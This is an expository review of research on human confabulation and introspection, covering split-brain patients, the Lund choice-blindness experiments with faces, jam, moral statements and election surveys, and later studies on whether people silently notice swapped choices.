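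There are also few patients, and the most quotable are the least typical. Flashed commands work only if the right hemisphere can process written words, and Gazzaniga reports that in most people it cannot handle even rudimentary language. P.S. was an exception whose right hemisphere could answer questions. When he was asked what job he would pick and the key word went to his right hemisphere, he spelled out "automobile race" in Scrabble letters, but he usually said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. His seizures had begun in the left side of his brain at about the age of two, which may be why his right hemisphere had so much language. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga warned that his case showed what is possible rather than what is normal. Newer patients are few too, and a Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract describes a study of eight, six of whom had had the complete operation.

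The interpreter's explanation may also have been a reasonable guess. Before his operation, the patient presumably had a reason whenever his hand pointed to something, and could usually say what it was. He had good grounds to assume that this was still true. Given a claw, a chicken and a shovel, it is also hard to think of a better explanation than the chicken shed. His mistake was to leave out "probably", as people often do.

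### Reasons and causes

Definitions of confabulation differ on whether the claim must be false. Some require that it be false and that the person maintain it despite contrary evidence. The philosopher William Hirstein requires only that the claim be ill-grounded and that the person not realise this. Turner and Coltheart count any unsubstantiated answer to a question when the person does not know the relevant information or cannot access it. Bortolotti prefers the definitions based on evidence, because someone with no evidence may be right by accident. The patient who said "boxer" gave a true answer, so it cannot be a confabulation under definitions that require falsity. The raised fists also supported the answer well, but it would be ill-grounded as a report of having read the word.

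A more serious dispute is about what people are doing when they answer a "why" question. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers in the stocking study, each of whom takes the pair on the far right and says that it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because it looked brightest to her. Her belief is false, since the pairs were identical, but she is right about her reason. Roberto confabulates, because he chose it for its position and wrongly thinks that brightness moved him. Swati also chose it for its position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice, so she gives the sort of reason that makes stockings worth buying and isn't misreporting a cause.

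If most shoppers were like Swati, and were justifying their choice rather than reporting its cause, Nisbett and Wilson would have learned little about introspection. The same idea fits the chicken shed answer, because the patient's task was to pick cards that went with the pictures, and he may have been defending the shovel as a match for the chicken. It does not fit P.S. saying "I needed to stretch", which is a claim about what made him get up. Nor does it explain why shoppers said no when interviewers asked directly whether position had affected them, which is a question about causes.

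Bortolotti thinks Roberto is the most plausible model for the participants, though she allows that some may have been like the others. She also finds problems with Sylvia's and Swati's explanations. The position of the stockings may have made them look brightest to Sylvia, in which case she knows her reason but not where it came from. Swati's justification does not fit four identical pairs, and looking for a justification led her to a false belief about stockings.

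The same question arises about moral judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was wrong but struggled to explain why. Some said the couple might have a baby or damage their relationship, although the story rules out both. Haidt thinks that disgust produced the judgment and that people looked for reasons later. But a person may hold that incest is wrong whatever its consequences, in which case there is no hidden cause for her to miss. Bortolotti replies by citing experiments that found that a bad smell or a dirty desk made people's moral judgments harsher without their knowing, since nobody thinks a smell is a reason for a moral judgment. This evidence now looks weaker, because later studies have found the effect to be small or absent.

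### What confabulation costs, and what it may be good for

Philosophers such as Carruthers have treated confabulation as a threat to self-knowledge, and the same worry arises when people give reasons for picking a face they had rejected. Bortolotti thinks this view is wrong about everyday cases, such as Roberto's explanation of why he chose a pair of stockings. Roberto knows which stockings he chose and that he prefers them, but he doesn't know how he came to prefer them. The harm comes mostly from the further beliefs that his explanation brings with it.

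Her example is a company director who hires Tim over Arya and says he was more confident and had more relevant experience. In fact, Arya performed just as well and had just as much experience, and the director may have been influenced by a bias she is unaware of. The director's explanation leaves her with false beliefs about both candidates, which could well affect whom she promotes or interviews next.

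But Bortolotti also argues that confabulation can help people gain knowledge. She cites evidence that people who see themselves as competent and fairly coherent are better at acquiring and using information, and persist longer with their goals. An explanation such as "it was the brightest" supports this self-image, while "I don't know" does not, and "because it was on the right" would be worse. On her account, the benefit is a side effect of confabulation, not the reason people do it.

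Bortolotti's argument is weakest where it moves from feeling competent in general to the effect of any one explanation. People might lose very little by occasionally admitting that they are not sure why they chose something, especially something as minor as stockings. In the hiring case, the director gets whatever benefit there is, while Arya loses the job. Bortolotti's best reply is that people who confabulate are not usually choosing between a good explanation and a bad one, because they do not know they are missing anything. This reply applies to the director only until somebody compares the two CVs.

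## The choice-blindness experiments

The split-brain studies had caught patients in a mistake about a single choice, and researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to do the same with ordinary people. They asked people to choose between two things, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it.

Many people answered as if nothing had happened. The researchers named this effect choice blindness, though strictly they recorded that people failed to report the swap, often while giving reasons for a choice they had not made.

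### Swapping the faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They told people in advance that they would sometimes ask for reasons, but not after which pairs. The 7th, 10th and 14th pairs were swap trials, in which the experimenter did the following:

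1. He held up face A in one hand and face B in the other. Behind A he had hidden a second card showing B, and behind B a second card showing A.
2. The participant pointed to, say, A.
3. He laid the cards face down on a black table, so that the hidden card showing B was now on top of A. He slid B across to the participant. A stayed where it was, with its black back against the black table and his sleeve over it.
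4. The participant picked up B, about two seconds after the faces had gone out of sight, and he asked why she had chosen it.

The participant was therefore looking at the wrong face while she explained her choice. *Choice Blindness*, Johansson's doctoral thesis (2006), says that a professional magician, Peter Rosengren, helped develop the trick. On three other trials, the experimenter handed over the right face and asked the same question, which gave the researchers ordinary explanations for comparison.

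Different groups had two seconds to choose, five seconds, or as long as they liked. For some people, the faces in the swapped pairs were moderately alike (5.7 on a ten-point similarity scale), and for others they were less alike (3.4).

### How many swaps people reported

The researchers dropped two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter had performed it badly. The other 118 had three swap trials each, 354 in total, and gave some sign that something was wrong on 46 of them (13%).

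After the last pair, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and eventually explained the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed a swap could go through the pictures and pick out the wrong ones. The researchers counted these claims even when people also picked out pictures that hadn't been swapped. Still, people detected no more than 26% of swaps by any measure. If the researchers had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have added only one detection to the original 46. Some of the later claims may therefore have come from people who noticed nothing until they heard about the trick.

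These percentages are shares of trials, but later papers sometimes report them as shares of people. The difference can be large, because someone given several swaps may notice only one. In an earlier computer version, 22 people were each given five swaps. They detected 32% of the swaps, but 13 of the 22 people (59%) detected at least one.

People who have caught one swap will be looking out for another, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated the detection rate without any trials that came after a person's first detection, and it was significantly lower. This correction makes sense for learning how people behave when they suspect nothing, but it can also make them look blinder than they are. Suppose half of the participants would notice every swap and the other half none, so that the true rate is 50%. After the correction, each person who notices contributes one trial and each of the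 others contributes three, so the rate falls to 25%. The uncorrected 13% and 26% are therefore safer to quote.

People with unlimited time detected more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but the two-second and five-second groups did not differ significantly. Most people given two seconds thought that was enough. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people detected no more than 27% of swaps on the spot. Overall, they were no better at detecting swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones, which is hard to explain if they simply mixed up the two women. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

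The researchers also described the experiment, as though it were a different study, to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have noticed such a swap. When they learned what had happened, many were surprised and some did not believe it. Kozuch and Nichols's students had mostly judged other people, but these participants overestimated their own ability to notice a swap minutes after failing to notice one.

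### What people said about faces they had not chosen

Johansson and colleagues had three raters, who did not know which trials were swaps, score each explanation from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. The raters found no difference between the explanations of swapped and real choices, though one would expect people to struggle to explain a choice they had not made. The average scores were near the middle of the scale, so people had not been uniformly bored or vague. The two sets of explanations also did not differ in laughter, use of the past tense, or how often people could give no reason. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of cases.

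The explanations were also about the same length, averaging 38 characters after a swap and 33 after a real choice. Explanations this short, only a few words each, leave little room for the two sets to differ.

To collect more speech to analyse, Johansson et al. repeated the experiment in 2006 with 80 people, new faces and four seconds to choose. They simply asked one group for reasons, and encouraged the other to keep talking for up to a minute. They then compared explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones on 30 measures taken partly from research on lying and on how language develops, such as pauses, words that express uncertainty, and variety of vocabulary. Only two of the 30 differed significantly, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. A second method, in which a computer compared word meanings based on the contexts where words normally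 appear, also found no difference. Both methods did find clear differences between men's and women's explanations, so they could detect at least some differences.

The more revealing analysis in the 2005 study compared people's explanations with the two faces. Some people mentioned a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These are clear cases of confabulation, because that feature cannot have been the reason for the choice. Others described the face they had originally chosen. In one example, a participant said she chose a woman because the woman smiled, although the woman in the picture she now held looked solemn. Her explanation kept a trace of the original choice, even though she had not reported the swap. An explanation went into either category only if the raters agreed unanimously. Most fitted neither, because remarks such as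 "she has a nice face" could apply to anyone.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up their explanations of real choices. On this view, truthful reports are the exception and researchers have to demonstrate them case by case. The similarity between the two sets of explanations is suggestive but does not establish this, because true and invented explanations can be equally long, detailed and confident. Someone who chose a woman for her smile would say much the same as someone who has just noticed the smile and supposes it must have been the reason.

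The timing should have favoured accurate reports. Johansson points out that his participants answered within a few seconds, which is inside the limit Ericsson set for accurately recalling a short train of thought. But the experimenter asked for reasons, and Ericsson and Simon distrusted that kind of question however soon it was asked. Participants might have done better if he had asked what went through their minds while they looked at the two faces.

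### Jam, moral opinions and an election

Choosing between photographs of strangers matters little to most people, so the Lund researchers also tried the method on consumer products, beliefs and voting choices.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stand in a supermarket and recruited 180 shoppers. Each tasted two jams and smelled two teas, said which of each pair they preferred, then sampled their choice again and explained it. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, and held a different jam or tea in each half. For either the jam or the tea, one researcher secretly turned both jars upside down while the other kept the shopper talking, so the shopper's second sample came from the option they had rejected.

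Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated topical issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. When people turned the page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to a patch of glue and came away, exposing the same statements with their meaning reversed, so that "forbidden" had become "permitted". People's ratings stayed in place and so now expressed the opposite view. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, including two whose statements had been reversed.

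Late in the 2010 Swedish general election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked voters to mark on a form how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). While each of 113 voters filled in the form, the experimenter filled in another that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. The voters explained some of the forged answers as their own and watched the experimenter add up the score. A control group of 47 went through the same steps with their real answers.

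These are the percentages of swaps or reversals that people detected:

| What people were explaining | At the time | By any measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face | 13% | 26% at most |
| Choice of jam | 14.4% | 33.3% |
| Choice of tea | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| General moral principles | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Topical moral issues | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Election policies | 22% | no separate figure |

The totals for jam and tea include people who said that the second sample tasted or smelled different but did not realise that it was the wrong one. These people remembered something of the first sample and accurately reported the difference, but they were mistaken about which jam or tea they had chosen.

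Most shoppers could probably tell the samples apart, since on average they rated the ease of doing so at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Unlike the participants who chose faces, they detected swaps more often between the least similar products than between the most similar. But they detected fewer than half of the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and tea that smelled of Pernod, an aniseed spirit.

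The researchers had expected people to pay more attention if they were going to take home whatever they chose. The promise of a gift made no difference for jam. For tea, people who expected a gift detected 19.6% of swaps, while those who did not detected 46.3%. Hall and colleagues suggest that the gift may have made people less willing to complain or, as they think more likely, that some people without a gift falsely claimed to have noticed. Under either explanation, the detection rate would partly reflect what people were willing to say.

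In the moral survey, people were more likely to correct a reversal the further their rating was from the middle of the scale. But they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of their most extreme ratings, where complete disagreement had become complete agreement or the other way round. People who said that their moral opinions were strong in general were no more likely than others to correct a reversal. In the election study, neither political engagement nor certainty about politics made a difference.

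In the moral survey, people missed about half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two. Many did more than agree politely. Raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and judged which position each person was arguing for. By their judgment, 53% of all participants argued unequivocally against their original opinion at least once.

However, a reversed statement is less conspicuous than a different face. The reversal may have changed only one word in a long sentence, and the experimenter then summarised the false position aloud ("so you do agree that..."). A person's own mark on a form is good evidence of what he thinks. People who corrected a reversal usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and someone less sure of himself might reasonably trust the form.

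Many of the questions also had good arguments on both sides. Someone who thinks the state should not read email may know why others disagree and have given some weight to their reasons. Hall and colleagues suggest that failing to notice a reversal may sometimes reflect openness to other views. This would explain why people argued so fluently for the reversed opinion, but not why they took it to be their own.

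### Whether people come to prefer what they were given

An early computer version of the experiment ended with a surprise memory test, in which people tended to remember the swapped picture as the one they had originally preferred. In the 2006 study, participants saw each pair of faces a second time and chose again. Johansson reports that after a swap they were much more likely to choose the face they had first turned down. The change was larger among people who had explained their choice at length or rated both faces for attractiveness. Looking for reasons also seemed to affect later judgments in Wilson and Schooler's jam study.

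People who later choose the swapped face don't necessarily like it more. They might wrongly remember choosing it the first time and choose it now to be consistent. Comparing accepted swaps with real choices could also overstate the effect of the swap, because people are more likely to accept a swap if they had little preference to begin with, and such people are more likely to change their minds even without one.

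The election study avoids this second problem because it compares everyone who received forged answers, including those who corrected some of them, with people whose answers were not forged. Voters marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line at the beginning and end. Those with forged answers moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side that the forged score favoured, while the others moved 1.7 millimetres towards the side that their real score favoured.

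Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the voters with forged answers were willing to consider changing sides, compared with the 10% or so of undecided voters in the polls. The 48% is made up of four groups, with a small difference due to rounding:

- 10% crossed from one coalition to the other.
- 19% began with a preference and became undecided.
- 6% began undecided and then chose a side.
- 12% were undecided throughout.

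The last two groups were undecided before the researchers altered their answers, and the final group did not change at all. A fairer estimate of the effect is therefore the 29% who gave up their original side, which is still a lot of people for the final weeks of a campaign. The researchers explained the trick straight afterwards, so we don't know whether anyone would have voted differently.

Voters also had a good reason to reconsider. A voter who saw her own answers add up to 10 for the left and 2 for the right had, as far as she could tell, learned something about which party suited her. Voters with more lopsided scores moved further, as one would expect if they were treating the score as evidence. About half of those whom the score did not influence cited their ideology or their past votes, which were better evidence about their politics.

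*Depolarizing American voters* found that giving Americans false feedback on their survey answers also made them see themselves as more open to the other side's candidate, at least briefly. Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible. The researchers think that people inferred their reasons from the answers they had supposedly given. They add that the results might have been different if the feedback had made people seem "wishy-washy" instead of open-minded.

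Researchers have mostly measured these changes soon after the swap. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) say that the increased preference for swapped options in earlier work appeared within seconds. A much larger study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Accepting a swap can evidently affect what people say they prefer a few minutes later, but these studies provide little evidence of a lasting change.

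### Applied studies

Researchers have extended the method beyond faces. The Lund laboratory's overview, *Choice Blindness*, reports the effect for objects chosen by touch, spoken decisions, gambles for money and products in a mock online shop, though several of these studies were unpublished when the overview appeared. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, applied the method to choosing a pension and analysed the explanations of people who did not detect the swap. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that making the choice more relevant to participants did not affect how often they missed a swap.

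Some of the work concerns choices with serious consequences for other people. *(Choice) Blind Justice*, by Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, reviews studies of eyewitness memory, suspect identification and false confessions, and discusses real cases in which choice blindness may have played a part. *This is the person you selected* (2014) cites an eyewitness experiment in which researchers switched a person's identity, and 39.8% of the participants still had not noticed when they filled in a questionnaire at the end. Witnesses who had chosen accurately from a line-up were more likely to say afterwards that they had noticed a switch, which suggests that weak memory is part of the reason people miss the switch.

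In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The experimenters altered some of their answers by sleight of hand, discussed the altered answers with them, and gave them a second questionnaire to test whether the alterations affected their later answers. The design matters for police work because a witness has more reason to trust an inaccurate record of her own statement than a stranger's account.

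Two studies from 2026 test other kinds of judgment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare unfamiliar texts, which companies pay people to do when they train AI models. People failed to detect 91% of the swaps, more than in any of the Lund experiments in the table. They were judging which text was better, and may have had less of a personal stake than someone choosing a jam. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026), published in *Human Factors* in April, examines the effect in applied military contexts, where acting on a swapped option could be dangerous.

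### What the results would mean for the god's-eye view

If most people did not notice the swaps and sincerely explained choices they had not made, the experiments would count most against the claim that introspection shows us the causes of our choices. A man who says he chose a woman for her earrings, when the woman he pointed to was not wearing any, cannot have seen the cause of his choice.

The experiments would also weaken the claim that introspection is accurate. A participant who says "I chose her for her earrings" is also reporting whom he preferred a few seconds ago, and he is wrong about that. This would go beyond what Nisbett and Wilson claimed, because the experimenter, who saw him point, knows his preference better than he does.

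The results would count against the claim that introspection is direct if people also infer their reasons for real choices from whatever is in front of them. The main evidence that they do is the similarity between their explanations of real and swapped choices, so the case is weaker. If explaining a choice at length alters the preference, that would count against the claim that introspection leaves the mind unchanged. But the person is also responding to false information, so the swap may cause most of the change.

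The experiments count least against completeness. A woman might be fully aware of preferring A as she points to it and have forgotten this two seconds later, when she picks up B. Johansson suggests, more radically, that she may never have had a detailed intention to compare with the result. In that case she overlooked nothing in her mind, because the only thing that had happened there was a process that led her to point.

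All of this depends on people not noticing the swaps, but some evidence suggests they notice more than they say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) report signs in pupils and behaviour that participants had detected swaps they did not mention.

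## Why people accept a switched choice

When Johansson and colleagues handed people the face they had turned down, most said nothing about it. Their silence can mean several things. Suppose a woman points to face A, receives face B, and explains why she likes B. At least four explanations are possible:

- She has no lasting memory of choosing A, so nothing about B strikes her as wrong.
- She notices the swap but does not mention it.
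- She hardly preferred A in the first place, and is happy to go along with B.
- She remembers choosing A, but she trusts the experimenter more than her own memory and decides that she must be mistaken.

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person, but they have different consequences for introspection. If a participant noticed the swap and kept quiet, she knowingly made up her reasons for liking B to be polite, so they are not a confabulation. If she forgot her original choice or overruled her memory of it, she is sincerely explaining a choice she never made.

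### Forgetting the choice

The Lund researchers have argued for years that forgetting is not the main reason people accept a switched choice, although people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces and some participants in the original experiment saw each pair for only two seconds. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis from their laboratory, reviews the evidence. In one study, people's recognition memory after a choice-blindness task was 84% accurate. In another, people who learned afterwards that there had been swaps remembered the swapped choices as accurately as the others. People who choose twice between the same faces also mostly choose the same one, but this only shows that their tastes are stable, since someone who prefers A will pick A again whether or not she remembers having done so.

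Vogel also had 200 people choose between faces online, with eight swaps each. Those who did not know about the swaps missed 58% of them. The others knew that the program would sometimes show the wrong face and were asked to catch it, but they still missed 24%. Reluctance to complain cannot explain these misses, because the researchers had asked people to point out the swaps. Some people do lose track of which face they chose, even when they are trying not to. The gap between 58% and 24% is harder to interpret, since people who know about the swaps probably look more carefully as well as speak more freely.

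In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the Lund procedure but had an expert guide people through a detailed description of some of their choices. People detected 33% of swaps without this interview and 80% with it, according to *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025).

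How to interpret this result depends on when the interview took place. If people described their choice before they saw the swapped face, the interview may have strengthened their memory of it. If they already had the wrong face in front of them, the interview must have helped them recover an unused memory. Either way, people can detect swaps much more often than the usual rates suggest. But to notice a swap, they only need to remember which face they chose. They could remember this and still describe their reasons wrongly, so the 80% detection rate does not show that the interview gave them access to those reasons.

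### Noticing and saying nothing

The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in 2006 that people might notice a swap but not report it. The experimenters never asked people to look out for swaps, so anyone who noticed one had no particular reason to mention it. The Lund researchers thought this unlikely because people seemed surprised when they learned about the trick.

Grassi and colleagues tested the objection in two experiments, published in December 2025. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had been rated higher in a photography competition. In the second, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces, shown in black and white. On 16 of the 30 trials they then saw a single picture for five seconds and explained why they had chosen it. On eight of these trials it was the picture they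 had rejected.

At the end, the researchers explained the swaps and gave people a sheet showing every pair, on which they marked the ones they thought had involved a swap:

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that they marked afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Reported swaps that they marked afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Pairs without a swap that they marked by mistake | 3% | 9% |

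With the colour photographs, people evidently remembered most of the swaps they had not mentioned. Only 10 of the 41 people said anything at the first swap, but 31 marked it later. Ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, and nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps and then gave reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Those who mentioned some swaps but not others mostly said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had made an error.

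A person who marks a swap afterwards may not have noticed it at the time. Someone who remembers talking about a picture of a harbour, and sees that she much prefers the mountain beside it, could infer that the pictures were swapped. Grassi and colleagues accept that such reasoning may have affected the answers. Their better evidence is what people said before they were told about the swaps. When asked whether anything about the first experiment had seemed special, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the wrong pictures. For the faces, 11 of 20 did. In the Lund experiment with the cards, a similar question had produced only one extra detection.

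The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. In both experiments, pupils were wider on swap trials than on ordinary ones, and about as wide when people said nothing as when they reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report, and conclude that people are less blind to their own choices than earlier studies claimed.

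That estimate comes mostly from the photographs. The estimate for the faces, which are closer to the original experiment, is 29%. This may be too low, since people also failed to mark almost half of the face swaps that they had pointed out aloud. But it is far too low to show that most people who said nothing in the Lund studies knew what had happened.

Other features of the experiments also call for caution. People in the first experiment guessed which photograph others had rated higher, and did not have to like it themselves. Neither experiment used a card trick. A person who sees the wrong picture on a screen can easily blame a bug or a slip of the finger. Someone who has just watched an experimenter slide her chosen card across the table has less reason to think anything went wrong. Eight swaps also give people more chances to become suspicious than three do, and people in both experiments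 reported more swaps as they went on. Some of the pupil comparisons rest on very little data. In the first experiment, pupils did not reliably widen on swaps that people neither reported nor marked afterwards, but there were only 16 such trials, from 11 people.

In the second experiment, pupils did widen on the swaps that people neither reported nor marked. These people may have noticed the swap and forgotten it by the end. Or their eyes may have responded to something they were unaware of, in which case wider pupils are not good evidence that a person knowingly kept quiet.

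The two groups also disagree about an earlier Lund study of pupil size. Vogel says there was very little difference between missed swaps and ordinary trials, and takes this as clear evidence against silent noticing. Grassi and colleagues say pupils were wider on missed swaps, though less so than on reported ones. Both descriptions could be accurate if the difference was small. The Lund researchers thought the widening might reflect extra mental effort, while Grassi and colleagues point out that people also took longer to respond on these trials, as they might if they sensed something was wrong. In his own study of 57 people in a brain scanner, Vogel found that regions involved in monitoring outcomes and in reasoning were more active when people detected a swap, but he found no such increase when they missed one.

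The large political study in Argentina also suggests that people partly notice the switches. In its online version, people answered 12 questions about politics and then reviewed four of their answers, two of which the program had moved to the other side of the scale. They left 55% of the 4,848 altered answers as they were and asked to change the other 45%, compared with only about 7% of the unaltered ones.

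*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* then looks at the 816 people who corrected neither alteration. Of these, 60% were less confident in both altered answers than in both of their real ones. If the alterations had made no difference, about one person in six would be expected to show this pattern. The altered answers were always mild, which might have lowered confidence by itself, but people were also less confident in them than in real answers of similar strength (74 against 80 out of 100). The researchers call this "unconscious detection", but the only evidence that it was unconscious is that people did not ask to change the answer. Somebody who thought "that's not quite what I meant, but never mind" would give the same responses.

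Tests of personality give less support to the idea that people keep quiet out of politeness. Vogel lists several studies that found no link between missing swaps and a tendency to please others or comply with requests. This helps the Lund group's case, but it does not rule out the reason Grassi's silent participants gave most often, which was that they assumed the swap was part of the experiment. A person need not be unusually compliant to assume this.

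### Having no strong preference

Some people may accept the swapped picture because they do not mind which one they get. One of Grassi's participants described a choice as "a 50:50 decision", and another reported just picking one because the photographs were similar. In both experiments, people who were more confident in a choice were more likely to report a swap. The odds of reporting one were about one and a half times as high, or a little higher, for each extra point on the nine-point confidence scale.

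The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett have suggested that people who seem blind to a swap may have changed their minds. Grassi and colleagues agree that this happens, but think people usually know they are doing it. A diner who ordered leek soup and received tomato might look at it, decide that it would do just as well, and tell a friend why tomato soup is a good choice. She has not misreported her mind, though she has left out that she first chose the leek.

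People do seem more likely to notice a swap when the options are familiar and matter to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. In Argentina, government supporters were especially quick to correct altered answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were quickest to correct those about corruption. These issues were central to each side's campaign.

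People in the online study also corrected about a quarter of the altered answers when they had expressed a weak opinion, and many more when they had expressed a strong one. But this comparison exaggerates the importance of caring, because alterations to strong opinions were also much easier to see. The program moved every altered answer to 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so an answer of 95 moved by 55 points and an answer of 55 by only 15.

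Indifference cannot fully explain why people accept a switched choice. Participants did not report more swaps when Grassi and colleagues offered them a better chance in a prize draw, although most were already well motivated. McLaughlin and Somerville analysed what people said about a swapped pension plan when they had failed to detect the swap. In 62% of the responses, people stuck to their original preference, while 20% implied a significant change. If people had generally accepted the swap because they were content with either option, we would expect more of them to argue for the plan they had been given.

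### Trusting the experimenter

People usually have good reason to think a researcher will hand back the card they chose. Marchant and colleagues tested whether participants report more swaps when they have less reason to trust the researcher.

In the first of three experiments, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and then explained each choice by clicking on a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose". One button was labeled "I chose the other card". There were 15 trials, with swaps on the 7th, 10th and 14th. Between the 8th and 9th, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error message and went to find help. An actor playing a researcher either fixed the problem confidently or made it obvious that he didn't know what he was doing.

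These are the percentages of students who reported each swap:

| Group | 7th trial (before the error) | 10th trial | 14th trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The rise to 44% is striking, but 44% is only 12 of 27 people. By the 14th trial, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

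The second experiment replaced the computer error with an actor, who posed as another participant and either praised or criticized the laboratory while chatting to students in the waiting room. Of the students who heard criticism, 25% reported the first swap, while none of the others did. This difference had also disappeared by the last swap. A third experiment, with 442 people online, used only a welcome message that made the researchers sound more or less experienced. It found a smaller effect, again only on the first swap.

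An incompetent researcher cannot have improved people's memory for a face they had already seen. He might have made them look harder at the faces that came next, so the results do not completely isolate the effect of trust. But in the second and third experiments, people who expected incompetence also clicked the button slightly more often when there had been no swap. This suggests that they had become more willing to report a problem, not just better at noticing one.

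An experiment from Lund shows how far people will follow outside evidence about their own choices. Vogel had 80 people choose between two faces by dragging a cursor to one of them. On some trials the program forced the cursor towards the other face, but then showed people the face they had wanted. They rejected it on 59% of these trials, with high confidence. They seem to have reasoned that if the cursor went to the wrong face, the result must be wrong too. Afterwards they were much less likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again.

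### Weighing memory against trust

Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, sketch a theory that combines memory and trust. The theory is Bayesian, meaning it treats a person's belief as a probability that changes with the evidence according to a fixed rule. On this account, people accept a swap when their belief that they are seeing the right picture outweighs the signs that they are not.

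An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that a swapped face looks wrong to people 60% of the time, because it does not match their memory. An ordinary face looks wrong only 3% of the time, because memory is imperfect. The feeling that something is wrong is therefore 20 times as likely after a swap. How much a person should make of that feeling depends on how common she thinks swaps are:

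| In 100,000 trials | If swaps happen 1 time in 1,000 | If swaps happen 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 100 | 5,000 |
| Swapped faces that look wrong | 60 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary faces that look wrong | 2,997 | 2,850 |
| Chance of a swap when a face looks wrong | 2% | 51% |

Multiplying the odds of a swap by 20 gives the same result. Odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%, and odds of 1 to 19 become 20 to 19, or about 51%.

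When a face looks wrong to a woman who thinks that swaps are very rare, she should conclude that she has almost certainly misremembered, even though her memory is quite good. Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about how often swaps happen. The original face experiment swapped 3 choices out of 15, and someone who knew this would be about 83% sure of a swap when a face looked wrong.

A participant who is 51% sure that her choice was swapped may still not want to tell the researcher that he has given her the wrong picture. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people report a swap only when the signs of one pass a threshold, which depends on how likely they think swaps are and on the downsides of complaining. They think the incompetent researcher mainly changed people's expectations, but he could also have made it less awkward to complain.

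The theory explains why people report more swaps as an experiment goes on, since each odd moment makes another swap seem more likely. One of Grassi's participants spoke up at the second swap to say that it was the second time this had happened. The theory also predicts that a long run of correct pictures will build trust. Vogel found that people who did not know about the swaps were less likely to catch the first one the later it came, though boredom would explain that just as well.

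The main weakness of the theory is that nobody has measured how likely participants thought a swap was, or how strong their memories were. Without those measurements, the theory could fit almost any detection rate. Researchers could test it by telling different groups that swaps happen on 1%, 10% or 50% of trials and checking whether their reports change by the predicted amounts.

### Evidence from inside and outside

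Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure one side of this balance directly. They showed 30 people a face and a spiral, superimposed, for five seconds at a time. On each trial, people chose which image to attend to. The two images pulsed in opposite rhythms, so a computer could use recordings from scalp electrodes to estimate which one a person was attending to, and how clearly.

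The computer then showed the person an image she had supposedly chosen. On 75% of trials it showed the image it estimated she had chosen, and on 25% it showed the other one. She then reported which image she had concentrated on and how sure she was. The researchers had warned everyone that the feedback would sometimes be false.

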